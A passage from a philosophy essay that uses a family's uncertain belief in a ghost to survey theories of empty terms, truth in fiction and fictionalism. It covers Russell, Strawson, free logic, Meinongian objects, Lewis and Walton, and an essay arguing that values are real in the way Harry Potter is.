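On the wide reading, the sentence means that it is not the case that the house has exactly one ghost and that ghost is happy, which is true. On the narrow reading, it means that the house has exactly one ghost and that ghost is not happy, which is false. Russell needed both readings to solve a puzzle. Either a sentence or its negation is supposed to be true, yet if we listed everything that is happy and everything that is not, the ghost would be on neither list. The wide reading is true even though the ghost is missing from both.

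P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that people do not react to sentences whose subject refers to nothing as they react to falsehoods. If a stranger seriously told you that the king of France was wise, you would not reply "That's untrue". You would suspect that the stranger was confused about France. Russell answered in 1957 with an imaginary country that bars from office anyone who thinks it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. Most people would find an atheist shifty if he took office there by claiming that the sentence was neither true nor false. Russell's reply is good, but together the two examples show only that "false" is the natural word for some of these sentences and not for others.

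"All ghosts are happy" does not contain "the", and most modern logicians read it as ∀x (Ghost(x) → Happy(x)), which means that anything that is a ghost is happy. Only an unhappy ghost could make this false, and there are no ghosts, so the sentence is true, or what logicians call vacuously true. "All ghosts are miserable" is vacuously true as well. The two sentences are consistent, and together they imply that there are no ghosts (assuming nobody is both happy and miserable). Logicians use this convention so that exactly one of "All ghosts are happy" and "Some ghost is not happy" is true. But a vacuous truth gives the family no reason to think that ghosts are doing well. Whether it should affect what the family does depends on how their utility function treats a house with no ghosts.

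### Sentences without a truth value

Gottlob Frege had taken a different view in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). He held that the reference of a whole expression depends on the reference of its parts, and that a sentence refers to its truth value. If one part refers to nothing, the sentence has no truth value, although it still has a meaning. Strawson reached a similar result by looking at what speakers do. Someone who says "The ghost is happy" presupposes that there is a ghost, and if there is none, the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise. The same applies to "The ghost is not happy," which has the same presupposition.

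In Frege's logic, "All ghosts are happy" is vacuously true because there are no ghosts, and the modern reading follows Frege. Strawson argued in 1952 that someone who says that all of John's children are asleep presupposes that John has children. If John has none, the statement has no truth value, and on this view neither does "All ghosts are happy".

"The ghost does not exist" is a problem for both of them. If any sentence containing an empty term lacks a truth value, this one should too, yet the family has just found out that it is true. Frege could answer that the sentence is really about the concept of being a ghost in this house, and denies that anything falls under it. This works well for descriptions but less well for a name such as "Vulcan", which has no obvious concept attached to it.

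Strawson himself noted another difficulty in 1964, when he conceded that "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems simply false. He suggested that this sentence differs from "The king of France is bald" in what it is about. The first is about the exhibition, whose visitors we can check, while the second is about someone who doesn't exist.

### Free logics

Classical logic does not allow empty terms, since it requires every name to refer to something in the domain. Logicians developed free logics, which drop this requirement, to reason with names like "Vulcan". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) explains that "free" is short for "free of existence assumptions". There are three kinds of free logic, which differ in how they treat atomic sentences, those that apply a predicate to one or more terms without "not", "and", "all" or similar words.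 In all three, the ordinary "all" and "some" cover only things that exist, so "All ghosts are happy" is vacuously true.

In negative free logic, every atomic sentence with an empty term is false. If there is no ghost, "The ghost is happy", "The ghost's happiness is 7" and even "The ghost is the ghost" are false, while "The ghost is not happy" is true. Aristotle seems to have thought along these lines, since he held that "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false if Socrates does not exist.

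The trouble is that a sentence's truth value can depend on which words we take as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "adult" and "minor", and the family's two moods work the same way. Suppose we take "happy" as basic and define "unhappy" as "not happy". "The ghost is happy" is atomic and therefore false, so "The ghost is unhappy" is true. If we take "unhappy" as basic instead, "The ghost is happy" is true. The family's utility function assigns 0 to one mood and 10 to the other, so a trivial choice of vocabulary would move the night's utility from 0 to 10. A defender can reply that the definition was careless. If "unhappy" means "exists and is not happy", the ghost is neither happy nor unhappy, which agrees with Aristotle. That repair seems broadly right to me, but someone must first decide which words need it.

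Positive free logic allows some atomic sentences with empty terms to be true. "The ghost is the ghost" is always true, and others can be too. One reason to adopt this logic is that people seem to say true things with empty names. "Gollum is more famous than Gödel" looks both atomic and true, and so might "The ghost is better known in the village than the plumber". Sainsbury disagrees, holding that reference failure always makes atomic sentences false.

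If every sentence must be true or false, however, a positive free logic needs some way to assign truth values that the facts do not determine. The encyclopedia's example is division by zero. "1/0 = 1/0" is automatically true, but for "1/0 ≤ 1/0" any consistent convention would do, and nothing favours one over another. We could make it true because "less than or equal to" is weaker than "equal to", but that only copies a pattern of reasoning that holds for real numbers. The same is true of "The ghost is happy" and "The ghost's happiness is 7": any truth value we give them is a convention. The best reply is that a convention can be useful, for example in a computer program that must return something when part of its input is missing.

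In neutral free logic, atomic sentences with empty terms lack a truth value, or have a third value that is neither true nor false. "The ghost exists" is an exception and is false, which removes one of the difficulties for Frege and Strawson. The logic also needs rules for compound sentences such as "If the ghost exists, the ghost is happy". Under Stephen Kleene's weak rules, a sentence lacks a truth value if any part of it does, so this one has none. Under his strong rules, a conditional with a false first half is true whatever the second half is, so this one is true.

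Under both sets of rules, "If the ghost is happy, then the ghost is happy" has no truth value, although it appears to be true because of its form alone. A neutral logician can accept this and say that logic only guarantees that such a sentence is never false.

### Supervaluations

Bas van Fraassen proposed a method in 1966 that keeps these logical truths without giving "The ghost is happy" a truth value. Atomic sentences with empty terms start out undecided. A completion treats the empty term as if it had a bearer and settles what is true of that bearer, without changing any fact about existing things. A sentence is true if it is true on every completion, false if it is false on every completion, and otherwise has no truth value.

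"The ghost is happy" is true on some completions and false on others, so it has no truth value, and neither does "The ghost is not happy". But "Either the ghost is happy or it is not" is true on all of them. Whether "The ghost's happiness is 7" has a truth value depends on how we read it. If it applies the predicate "has a happiness of 7" to the ghost, it has none. If it identifies the ghost's happiness with the number 7, it is false, because in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an identity between a term that refers and one that does not is false before any completions are considered.

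Oddly, the method allows an inference to be valid when the corresponding conditional is not a logical truth. "Something is happy" follows from "The ghost is happy", because the premise can be true on every completion only if "the ghost" refers to something that exists. Yet "If the ghost is happy, then something is happy" is not a logical truth, because a completion can make the nonexistent ghost happy while nothing that exists is. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a broader objection in 1996, that a sentence which cannot be evaluated cannot be supervalued either. It is unclear, on this objection, why facts about pretend bearers should make anything true. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that the completions test whether a sentence's truth depends on the empty term at all, rather than providing evidence about a ghost. "Either the ghost is happy or it is not" passes this test because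 it is true on every completion.

### Nonexistent objects and gappy propositions

Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, held that we can think and speak truly about objects that do not exist. On such a view, "the ghost" refers to an object that does not exist. Logicians model this with an inner domain of existing things and an outer domain of nonexistent ones. They can then add a second kind of "all" and "some" that covers both.

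The addition is useful, as the family's old argument shows: the ghost knocks, whatever knocks exists, so the ghost exists. This argument is invalid in a positive free logic, where "whatever" covers only existing things and the second premise is therefore trivial. If "whatever" also covers nonexistent things, the argument is valid, as it first appears to be, even if its first premise is false. Bueno, in *Referring to Nothing*, resists free logic and prefers quantifiers that do not require what they cover to exist.

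In *Nonexistent Objects* (1980), Terence Parsons developed this into a theory of what the objects are like. For every set of ordinary properties, which he called nuclear, there is an object that has exactly those properties. The ghost would be the object with the properties the family ascribes to it, such as having died in the house and making the knocks. If the family's account includes being happy last night, then "The ghost is happy" is true. If the account doesn't specify the ghost's mood, the object is incomplete and is neither happy nor unhappy. "The ghost is happy" is then false, and "The ghost is not happy" is true only in the sense that the object lacks the property of being happy. "All ghosts are happy" is vacuously true if "all" covers only existing ghosts, but false if it also covers nonexistent ones, since some of those are miserable.

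Russell objected to any such theory. If there is an object for every set of properties, then one such object is golden, a mountain and existent. It therefore exists, and we could create a golden mountain by describing it. Parsons replied that existence is not a nuclear property, so it cannot go into the set. This reply blocks the argument, but it relies heavily on a distinction that he explained mostly by example.

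Graham Priest argued instead, in *Towards Non-Being* (2005), that an object has the properties in its description only in the possible or impossible worlds where the description holds. In the actual world, a nonexistent ghost can be feared or thought about, but it cannot knock or feel anything. "The ghost is happy" is therefore false, and "The ghost is not happy" is true. It also follows that nobody can bring a mountain into existence by describing it. The theory requires worlds and nonexistent objects that many philosophers would rather do without.

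David Braun avoids nonexistent objects in *Empty Names* (1993). He starts from the view that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. If the lodger's name is Tom, "Tom is happy" expresses a proposition made up of Tom and the property of being happy, which we can write as ⟨Tom, being happy⟩. If "the ghost" works as a name and has no bearer, the sentence expresses a proposition with a gap in it:

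⟨ __ , being happy⟩

Braun counts this as false, because nothing in the gap has the property, and counts its negation as true. These results match those of negative free logic. One objection is that "The ghost is happy" and "Santa Claus is happy" then express the same gappy proposition, although a child can believe one and doubt the other. Braun replies that people can believe a single proposition in different ways, and that this is how the two beliefs differ. Anyone who thinks names contribute only their bearers to a proposition needs a similar reply when one real person has two names, so the problem is less new than it seems.

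| Account | "The ghost is happy" | "The ghost is not happy" | "All ghosts are happy" | "The ghost's happiness is 7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | False | True (wide scope) or false (narrow) | True | False |
| Frege | No truth value | No truth value | True | No truth value |
| Strawson | No truth value | No truth value | No truth value | No truth value |
| Negative free logic | False | True | True | False |
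| Positive free logic | Set by convention | Opposite of the convention | True | Set by convention |
| Neutral free logic | No truth value | No truth value | True | No truth value |
| Supervaluations | No truth value | No truth value | True | False as an identity, otherwise no truth value |
| Parsons | True if part of the description, otherwise false | Opposite of the previous answer | True of existing ghosts, false of all ghosts | True if part of the description, otherwise false |
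| Priest | False | True | True | False |
| Braun | False | True | True | False |

### How people judge such sentences

Russell and Strawson both appealed to what people would naturally say, and later researchers asked people directly. In *Experimenting with the king of France*, Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) tested 33 native English speakers, most of them British, and excluded one who did not finish. In what was presented as a trivia quiz, participants read 253 sentences one at a time and pressed a button for "true", "false" or "can't say". Most sentences were ordinary, such as "Paul McCartney was a member of The Beatles". The other 88 used eight empty descriptions, each in eleven kinds of sentence. The descriptions included the king of France, the emperor of Canada, the Pope's wife, the coral reefs of Brighton and the volcanoes of Kent.

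The results below give one example for each kind of sentence, with the average percentage of each answer across all eight descriptions.

| Example | True | Can't say | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king of France is bald | 3.1 | 19.1 | 77.8 |
| France has a king, and he is bald | 1.9 | 9.5 | 88.6 |
| The king of France isn't bald | 21.3 | 33.9 | 44.9 |
| The king of France is not on a state visit to Australia this week | 45.6 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
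| The king of France is not married to Carla Bruni | 71.8 | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| The king of France, he did not call Sarkozy last night | 46.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Sarkozy, he did not call the king of France last night | 64.9 | 19.5 | 15.7 |

On Strawson's view, most people should answer "can't say" to "The king of France is bald", but fewer than a fifth of the answers were "can't say". That seems to favor Russell. However, if the sentence is simply false, as Russell held, its negation should be true on the wide reading, and only 21.3% of answers to "The king of France isn't bald" were "true". Russell's defenders can say that people were unsure which scope to give "not". They would then have to explain why people chose the wide reading so much more often when the sentence mentioned Carla Bruni.

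Two linguists had already suggested why mentioning Carla Bruni might make a difference. Peter Lasersohn pointed out in 1993 that if someone says the king of France is sitting in this chair, and the chair is empty, we can reject the sentence without thinking about French royalty. Kai von Fintel added in 2004 that the sentence only has to mention something we could check, such as who is visiting Australia. The results fit both suggestions. People accepted negated sentences more often when the sentences mentioned a checkable person or place, and more often still when they already knew the relevant fact, that Bruni was married to Nicolas Sarkozy. Strawson's point about the topic of a sentence also has some support, since people said "true" more often when Sarkozy was mentioned first than when the king was.

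By the same reasoning, the family could look in the cellar and agree that the ghost is not there without first agreeing on whether there is a ghost. There is nowhere they could look to check "The ghost is not happy."

The averages combine participants who answered in different ways. Four answered almost as Russell would have, calling 94.4% of the positive test sentences false and 83.8% of the negated ones true. Seven others chose "can't say" for at least three of the eight sentences like "The king of France is bald", which is closer to Strawson's view. These groups are too small to be strong evidence on their own, but they suggest that English speakers may not share a single rule for empty descriptions.

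Abrusán and Szendrői conclude that their results are compatible with Russell's theory, Strawson's, and Robert Stalnaker's from the 1970s, provided that each also takes account of how people check sentences. On Stalnaker's theory, "The king of France is bald" is false, but it is also inappropriate to say when everybody in the conversation knows that there is no king. People can press "false" for the positive sentence because it is false, and hesitate over the negated one because it is true but inappropriate. Abrusán and Szendrői regard this as the most straightforward explanation, since the other two theories need further assumptions. The theories are harder to compare because some participants may have used "false" to mean "I don't accept this". If so, Strawson could accept the 77.8% figure and still hold that the sentence has no truth value.

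*Not so squeamish, Your Majesty* (Thalmann 2025) used three-way judgements of truth to compare empty descriptions with descriptions that fit several things. People treated sentences about something that did not exist much like plain falsehoods. When several things fitted the description, they treated the sentence differently from both true and false ones, and their answers varied more, which Thalmann takes as a sign of uncertainty. Lewis treated "the moon of Venus" and "the moon of Mars" alike, as naming nothing. If Thalmann is right, ordinary speakers don't treat them alike. They would reject a sentence about the ghost when nothing qualifies as the ghost, and hesitate when the warm pipes and the running boiler both do.

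Vacuous truth is the least accurate prediction in these experiments. In an online survey, 54 English speakers in the United States judged sentences such as "Every American king lives in New York", which are true on the standard reading of "every". Participants answered "false" 66% of the time and "can't say" 31% of the time, leaving about 3% for "true". Logicians can keep the convention because it is useful, as mathematicians do, but they should not expect ordinary speakers to judge "All ghosts are happy" true.

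Experiments of this kind can count against a theory of what ordinary sentences mean, particularly one that doesn't account for how people check those sentences. They can't show that the ghost's happiness has a true value. If people would press "false" for a happiness of 7, they would presumably do the same for a 3 or a 10, so their answers wouldn't identify any number as the true one.

### Where a number could come from

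"The ghost's happiness" is a function applied to a term, like "the square of 5" or "the height of Tom". In classical logic, every function must return a value for everything in the domain, and every term must refer. Free logic also allows partial functions, which return no value for some inputs. Division is the standard example, because it has no value when the divisor is 0. If the happiness function has values only for beings that exist, "the ghost's happiness" has no value, just like "1/0", and no theory of truth will give it one. The accounts of Russell, Strawson, Priest and Braun all have the same result, as do the negative and neutral logics.

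A stipulation would supply a number. Frege used stipulations in his formal system, despite his view of ordinary language, because he wanted every expression in the system to refer. Rudolf Carnap later gave a simple form of the rule, in which "the A" refers to the one thing that is A if there is exactly one, and otherwise to a chosen object that is the same for every failed description. If the family chose 0 as that object, "the number that measures the ghost's happiness" would refer to 0, and "The ghost's happiness is 0" would be true. But "The happiness of the king of France is 0" would also be true, and 0 is the worst mood on the child's scale. Choosing 5 would give an empty house the same score as a house with a ghost in a middling mood. The rule is consistent with either choice, but it gives no guidance on which number to pick.

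The family might apply the rule to "the ghost" instead. If the chosen object were the cat, the ghost's happiness would be the cat's happiness. That is a real quantity, assuming cats have a level of happiness, but it is unrelated to the nights of knocking.

Logicians call a function non-strict if it can return a value even when part of its input is missing. Suppose a candle costs 1 whatever the ghost's mood, and we write the cost of the night as a function of the number of candles and the mood. With two candles, the cost is 2 even if "the ghost's mood" refers to nothing, because the function doesn't use the mood. Positive free logic can handle such functions, which also occur in some programming languages. In those languages, an empty expression may stand for an error object, and a calculation that depends on it returns an error message. The utility of a night does depend on the ghost's mood,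 so calculating it this way in the family's model would return an error.

For totals, mathematics does give a number without an arbitrary choice. The total happiness of two separate groups must be the sum of their totals. Adding a group with nobody in it should change nothing, so that group's total must be 0. If there are no ghosts, their total happiness is therefore 0. Their average happiness would be 0 divided by 0, which has no value. A family that cared about the total could use this 0, but it reflects the absence of ghosts and doesn't measure any ghost's mood.

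Supervaluations give a range of utilities. Suppose we allow only completions on which the ghost has one of the family's two moods, and the mood determines the night's utility. The utility is then 10 on some completions and 0 on the others. "The utility is at least 0" is true on all of them, but no single number is correct on all. To get a single figure, we would have to weight the completions. If we used the family's original probabilities after a quiet night, we would just get the family's expected utility of 8 again. The method of supervaluations does not supply these weights, which come from the family's model of a ghost.

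Parsons's theory can make "The ghost's happiness is 7" true without a convention about missing values, because the 7 comes from the ghost's description. If the child's mark is part of what the family believes about the ghost, the nonexistent object has a happiness of 7. If a sister gives it a 4, either the family's account contains both marks or the children are describing two different objects. For Priest, the ghost has a happiness of 7 in worlds where the child's account is correct, and in those worlds someone has died, remained in the house and is fairly happy.

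## What is true within a story or a model

Most people would agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, although they know he never existed. They mean that he lived there in Conan Doyle's stories. The family could defend its talk about the ghost in the same way. The ghost might be happy tonight in the family's account, in the village's traditions about the dead, or in the model with the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, even though there is no ghost in the house.

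People can check some claims of this kind. *Tales Tall and True* describes the logician John Woods's test of whether people could bet on a question and settle the bet. People can settle a bet about what Delilah does in the Bible by looking it up, but nobody could settle a bet on who cut the present king of France's hair. If the youngest child writes her marks for the ghost in a notebook, the family can settle a bet on whether last night's mark was a 7. Philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true and what to say when the notebook is blank.

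### Lewis's analysis

Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) treats "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". The longer sentence can be true even though "Holmes" refers to nobody. Lewis has to explain what makes such sentences true, and the explanation can't only be that Conan Doyle wrote them down, because Holmes also has a liver in the stories and Conan Doyle never mentions it.

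Lewis first considers defining what is true in a story as what is true in the possible worlds where its plot happens. In *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, García-Carpintero gives two reasons why Lewis rejects this definition. First, we may need to know what is true in a story before we can say what its plot is, so the definition explains little. Second, the plot could happen by coincidence. In Kripke's example, a Victorian detective happens to do everything Holmes does, but Conan Doyle's name "Holmes" still doesn't refer to anyone. Lewis therefore turns to the worlds in which somebody tells the same story as known fact, because a storyteller pretends to report things he knows.

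The strictest version of the analysis counts only what is true in every such world. On this version it is not true in the stories that Holmes has two nostrils, since nothing in them rules out a third. Lewis's other two versions add a background:

- *Analysis 1.* A claim is true in a story if some world where a teller relates the story as known fact and the claim holds is more like the actual world, on balance, than any world where a teller does so and the claim fails.
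- *Analysis 2.* The same, except that the comparison is with worlds that match the beliefs openly shared in the community where the story began.

Analysis 1 makes too many things true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then he also had them in the Holmes stories. Analysis 2 avoids this because nobody had a belief about the number. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out, Analysis 2 would put ghosts into many stories that never mention them, because the community believed in ghosts.

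The mood of the family's ghost "in the story" depends on whose background beliefs we add, so the two analyses can give different results. Suppose everyone in the village believes that the dead are miserable during Lent, but the family's account does not mention Lent. The ghost is then miserable during Lent on Analysis 2, but need not be on Analysis 1, because the actual dead feel nothing.

Both analyses leave some questions open. Inspector Lestrade has type O blood in some of the nearest worlds and another type in others, so it is not true in the stories that he has type O, nor that he has another type. Fredrik Haraldsen suggests that the nearest worlds may still determine parts of a character's psychology that the author never describes, because there may be a fact about how someone who acted as the character does would feel. A ghost that hums on the stairs is probably happy in the nearest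 worlds, but its humming is much less likely to fix its happiness at 7.3 rather than 7.4.

The family's model has a larger gap. It is true in the model that the ghost is happy with probability 0.8 after a quiet night, but not that the ghost *was* happy last night. The model allows a quiet night with either mood, and nothing in the actual house seems to make one kind of world nearer than the other. On Gregory Currie's rival definition, a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the imagined teller believes it. This gives the same answer, since the family is only 80% confident. Truth in the model therefore gives the family only the expected utility of 8 it already had, not the 10 or the 0.

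A village tradition has many tellers, and Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) allows an audience to combine them, as students of history combine sources. A dragon in one tale can then breathe fire because dragons in other tales do. Tellers can also contradict one another, or themselves. Conan Doyle puts Dr Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. Lewis first counted only what is true in every consistent version of such a story. In the postscripts he prefers to count whatever is true in at least one version, without joining the contradictory claims together. If the grandmother's account makes last night a happy one and an uncle's makes it unhappy, the first method gives the ghost no mood, and the second makes it true that the utility was 10 and also true that it was 0.

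Lewis is willing to keep both methods, as two senses of truth in an inconsistent story. García-Carpintero argues that the choice should depend on the correct interpretation of the particular fiction, which depends on what its author was inviting people to imagine. This is a sensible way to read a novel, but it doesn't help the family, who were trying to describe their house, not inviting anyone to imagine something.

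Stories can also change as people add to them. The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds discusses the claim "Holmes is dead", which was apparently true in the stories in 1893 but turned out to be false in 1903, when Conan Doyle brought him back. Models can change too. When the family raised the ghost's prior probability of being happy from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability that it had been happy on any past quiet night rose from 0.8 to 0.90. If the ghost were a lodger, we would say that the family had corrected its estimate of how he had felt, but if the ghost's mood is only what is true in the model, there was nothing to correct.

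### Make-believe

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton explains truth in fiction in terms of what people are supposed to imagine. A prop is a real object that, together with the rules of a game, determines what they should imagine. Sonia Sedivy recalls Walton's example of children playing a game in which tree stumps are bears. A stump hidden under leaves is a bear in the game even if no child has noticed it, so the children can be wrong about how many bears there are and can find out the right number.

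The household could have a game of this kind, in which a quiet night counts as a night with a happy ghost. If a night is quiet, the ghost is happy in the game, and the night's utility is 10 rather than 8. A child who dreamed that she heard knocking, and concludes that the ghost was unhappy, is mistaken. Unlike Lewis's analysis, the game gives a definite value for every night. But if someone lines the walls with felt and every night is quiet from then on, the ghost is also happy every night, because in the game a good mood consists only of quiet.

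A rule that warm pipes count as a happy ghost would still apply with the felt in place. In version A, it would give the ghost a mood that nobody could know until someone opened a wall. Semeijn (2023) explores a version of Walton's theory that excludes such unknown facts by applying the rules only to props that the players commonly believe in. The hidden stump would then not count as a bear. Semeijn considers the objection that truth in fiction should not depend on the players' states of mind. This objection seems right for the household, since the family wants the ghost to be happy on nights when everyone is asleep.

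Walton sets aside some questions about fiction as silly, such as how Othello produces superb verse in such distress. García-Carpintero reports a distinction from Robert Williams and Richard Woodward. When neither a claim nor its opposite is true in a fiction, readers may be free to imagine either, or they may be meant to imagine neither. Questions about the second decimal place of the ghost's happiness seem to belong to the second group, unless the game has a rule that covers them. If the rule is ten minus the number of knocks, then three knocks make the ghost's happiness exactly 7. That figure is precise and anyone can check it, but it only reflects the number of knocks.

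The family could keep using such a rule after they stopped believing in the ghost. Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, discusses make-believe that people use to understand the props themselves. The family could still say "The ghost was cheerful last night" as a pleasant way of saying that the night was quiet. The sentence would often be true, but it would give them no reason to care about anything except the noise.

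### Characters as abstract creations

Kripke holds that fictional characters, unlike Meinong's nonexistent objects, do exist. In his view, they are abstract things that people create by writing and telling stories. Amie Thomasson developed a similar view in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999). She argues that a character depends on its author to come into existence, and continues to exist only while some copy or memory of the work survives.

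Howell (1998), in *Fiction, semantics of*, says that if Anna Karenina is an abstract thing, she is not a woman and only has the property that Tolstoy's novel describes her as one. Likewise, the family's ghost would exist and could really be better known in the village than the plumber, but it would not be happy. It would only have the property that the child gave it a 7 for happiness. If the child forgot to mark it, the ghost would lack that property, and no hidden level of happiness would be missing from the notebook.

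The view needs an extension to cover the family's ghost, because the family was not writing fiction. Nathan Salmon has argued that people also create abstract objects by mistake, as astronomers did when they posited the planet Vulcan. Suppose the family did this with its ghost. If they cared about the abstract character, they could guarantee it a good night by writing a cheerful entry in the notebook. Such an entry presumably would not satisfy them.

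### Questions inside and outside a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions about existence asked within a framework from questions about the framework itself. A framework is a way of talking about some kind of thing, with rules for finding out what is true of it. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is an internal question, and anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic can answer it. "Are there really numbers?", as philosophers ask it, is an external question. Carnap thought that external questions have no true or false answers, and that we should ask instead whether the framework is useful enough to adopt.

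"Is the ghost happy tonight?" is a question internal to the family's way of talking about ghosts. The rules are to listen for knocks and apply Bayes' rule, which gives a probability of 0.8 after a quiet night. No rule turns this probability into a yes or a no. "Are there ghosts?" is trivial within this framework, because the rules presuppose a ghost. Someone could also use it to ask whether the family should keep talking this way. The family might decide to, since the repaired model predicts quiet nights at the correct rate in both versions of the house.

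But most people who ask whether there are ghosts want to know whether somebody who has died is in the house. That question belongs to the ordinary framework of things in space and time. Carnap also placed the question of whether unicorns are real or imaginary in that framework, and thought people should answer it by investigation. His distinction separates the two questions about the ghost, but it does not make the ghost's existence a matter of convenience.

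W. V. Quine objected in 1951 that the line between internal and external questions depends on how we happen to divide up our language. "Are there numbers?" looks external if numbers have a vocabulary of their own, and internal if "number" is one word among others in a language about everything. Ghosts illustrate his objection well, because "Are there ghosts?" can be a trivial, practical or empirical question.

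### Two relatives and one ghost

Peter Geach published a puzzle in 1967 about two people whose thoughts seem to concern the same nonexistent thing. Hob thinks that a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she, the same witch, killed Cob's sow. A reporter who knows that there are no witches could truthfully say all this. The puzzle is what "she" means. The obvious analysis is

∃x (x is a witch ∧ Hob thinks x blighted Bob's mare ∧ Nob wonders whether x killed Cob's sow)

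but this requires a real witch. If we place the witch inside Hob's belief, so that he merely thinks there is one, "she" in the other half of the sentence has nothing to refer back to. We could replace "she" with "the witch who blighted Bob's mare", but Nob may never have heard about the mare.

Suppose an aunt thinks the ghost of an ancestor called Agnes was happy last night, and an uncle thinks Agnes was silent out of misery. If a woman called Agnes lived and died in the house, they are both thinking about her. Even if the grandmother invented Agnes, the aunt and uncle still seem to disagree, rather than to be talking about different things.

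Salmon answers that people like Hob and Nob have the same mythical object in mind, which exists but is abstract and therefore not a witch. An abstract Agnes has no feelings, so the aunt and uncle would both be wrong. Another answer is that the relatives' thoughts have a common origin because both heard about Agnes from the grandmother, even though that history ends in what Donnellan called a block. This explains why they would not be disagreeing with a stranger who had independently invented a ghost called Agnes. It works less well for Hob and Nob if nothing connects their beliefs, though then it is also less clear that they are thinking about the same witch.

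On either answer, the relatives can talk about the same thing even if no view of its mood is correct. They could settle a bet about what the grandmother told them, but if she never mentioned silent nights, they couldn't use her story to settle a bet about those.

### An object seen only on a screen

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* applies the idea of fiction to a person's values, rather than to the things the person values, such as ghosts. Wentworth and Lorell ask the reader to imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. A one-off program generated the video, so there is no real squirgle. A viewer can still recognise the same squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch. They say the squirgle is "a thing" exactly to the extent that the images can be described compactly as many views of one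 object. Harry Potter, whom people see through pages and cinema screens, is a thing in the same sense.

For a person's values, the screen corresponds to the stream of reward signals in the brain, which people treat as evidence about what they value. A person has actual values to the extent that a single consistent valuation would compactly explain many of those signals. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the signals might not compress in this way, and say that a sceptic who denied that the person had any actual values to estimate would then be entirely correct.

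The account also needs to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in what they believe about those values. If the screen shows one squirgle at first and a different one later, the squirgle has changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in the earlier images too, only the viewer's belief has changed. Wentworth and Lorell treat ageing and pregnancy as changing a person's values, because both alter the person's reward signals over a long period. Someone who thinks they want power may feel unexpectedly squeamish about trampling on others to get it. If they would have felt this way at any earlier time, they have learned something about the values they already had.

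Wentworth and Lorell treat bad data similarly. In their view, just as a viewer blames the television when half the screen turns blue, a person who feels a drug rush should suspect that the drug is interfering with the signals. A reader replies that some people say they simply like the drug and plan to take it again. The reader thinks these people differ from those who disown the rush in how they feel about their own drug use, and that neither group has discovered which signals are faulty.

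### Applying the compression test

In the household example, recording a thousand nights at one binary digit, or bit, per night takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows that 62% of nights are quiet can give more common patterns shorter codes and use about 958 bits on average. The repaired ghost model makes the same predictions, so using it also takes about 958 bits, plus a little extra to specify three numbers instead of one. By this test, the ghost's mood does not count as a thing in the record. But the test misses the two-state cause that exists in version A.

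Now suppose that the ghost's mood lasts for a week at a time, and the ghost is happy in 70% of weeks. Quiet nights then come in clusters, and a model with a weekly mood needs only about 830 bits to describe a thousand nights, so the hidden variable is useful. But the saving would be the same if the clusters came from a boiler on a weekly timer instead of a ghost's mood.

One reader of the essay distinguishes three senses in which a concept might be "real". It may correspond to something physical, so that perfect knowledge of the physical world would remove all uncertainty about it. It may correspond to something in another domain, such as mathematics or the canonical Harry Potter stories. Or it may only help to predict what people observe. The reader thinks that the essay's title suggests the first sense and its comparison with Harry Potter suggests the second, but that its argument establishes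 only the third.

One answer in the same discussion is that any latent variable can belong to a fictional world. The example is a model of a gas in which the particles' velocities depend on a temperature, T. Even someone who knew every velocity would be slightly uncertain about T. But we can imagine a program that stores a value of T and generates the velocities from it, and in that world we could look up T.

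This does not work for the ghost. We can imagine a program that picks the ghost's mood and then generates a quiet night or knocks. If we run it many times with the family's original numbers and keep only the quiet nights, the ghost is happy in 80% of them and unhappy in the rest. Its mood is definite in every run, but the family's night was not a run of the program, so nothing makes any one run the true one. If the family picks a run in which the ghost is happy, it is choosing the ghost's mood rather than discovering it.

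Another objection is that Wentworth and Lorell leave out the author. Harry Potter appears consistently in the books because a real person wrote them, and reward signals likewise come from the nervous system, and ultimately from the genome and its evolution. They answer that the Harry Potter in J. K. Rowling's head may differ from the one in the books, and that by a person's values they mean the pattern in the reward signals, whatever evolution "intended". This is a fair answer about whose version of the values counts, but it leaves a difficulty about truth. Suppose the video never shows the back of the squirgle. There is a fact about whether the back is scratched if the program stored a complete three-dimensional object, but not if it only drew the front. The images could be identical in both cases, just as the record of nights is in versions A and B.

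Readers also worry that the account reduces values to reward. One gives the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they lack it, when it becomes rewarding, and would rather say that the rats valued staying in bodily balance all along. This fits the account if one constant set of values compresses the rewards better than two different sets. A harder case is a person who loses all reward signals and receives a controller for programming new ones. They would presumably use their values to decide which rewards to restore, and could hardly learn what they value from signals they had written themselves. The reply in the discussion is that this is like restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy, and the database is still the normal source of the information. The comparison is reasonable, but it means accepting that something other than reward signals can preserve a person's values,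 which makes it harder to say that the values are just a pattern in the signals.

Compression supports some true claims. A viewer can rewind the video and see that the squirgle has a scratch, and anyone can calculate which of two models describes a record in fewer bits. But the ghost's happiness never appears in the record, and the weekly model would still need 830 bits if nobody in the house felt anything. Compression therefore summarizes the nights well without giving the mood a true value. The family's preferences have a better claim to be real in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, since a lasting wish for the ghost to be happy could explain many of the family's pleasures and disappointments, and it could be true that they have this wish even if it is never true that the ghost is happy.

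## Realism and anti-realism about latent variables

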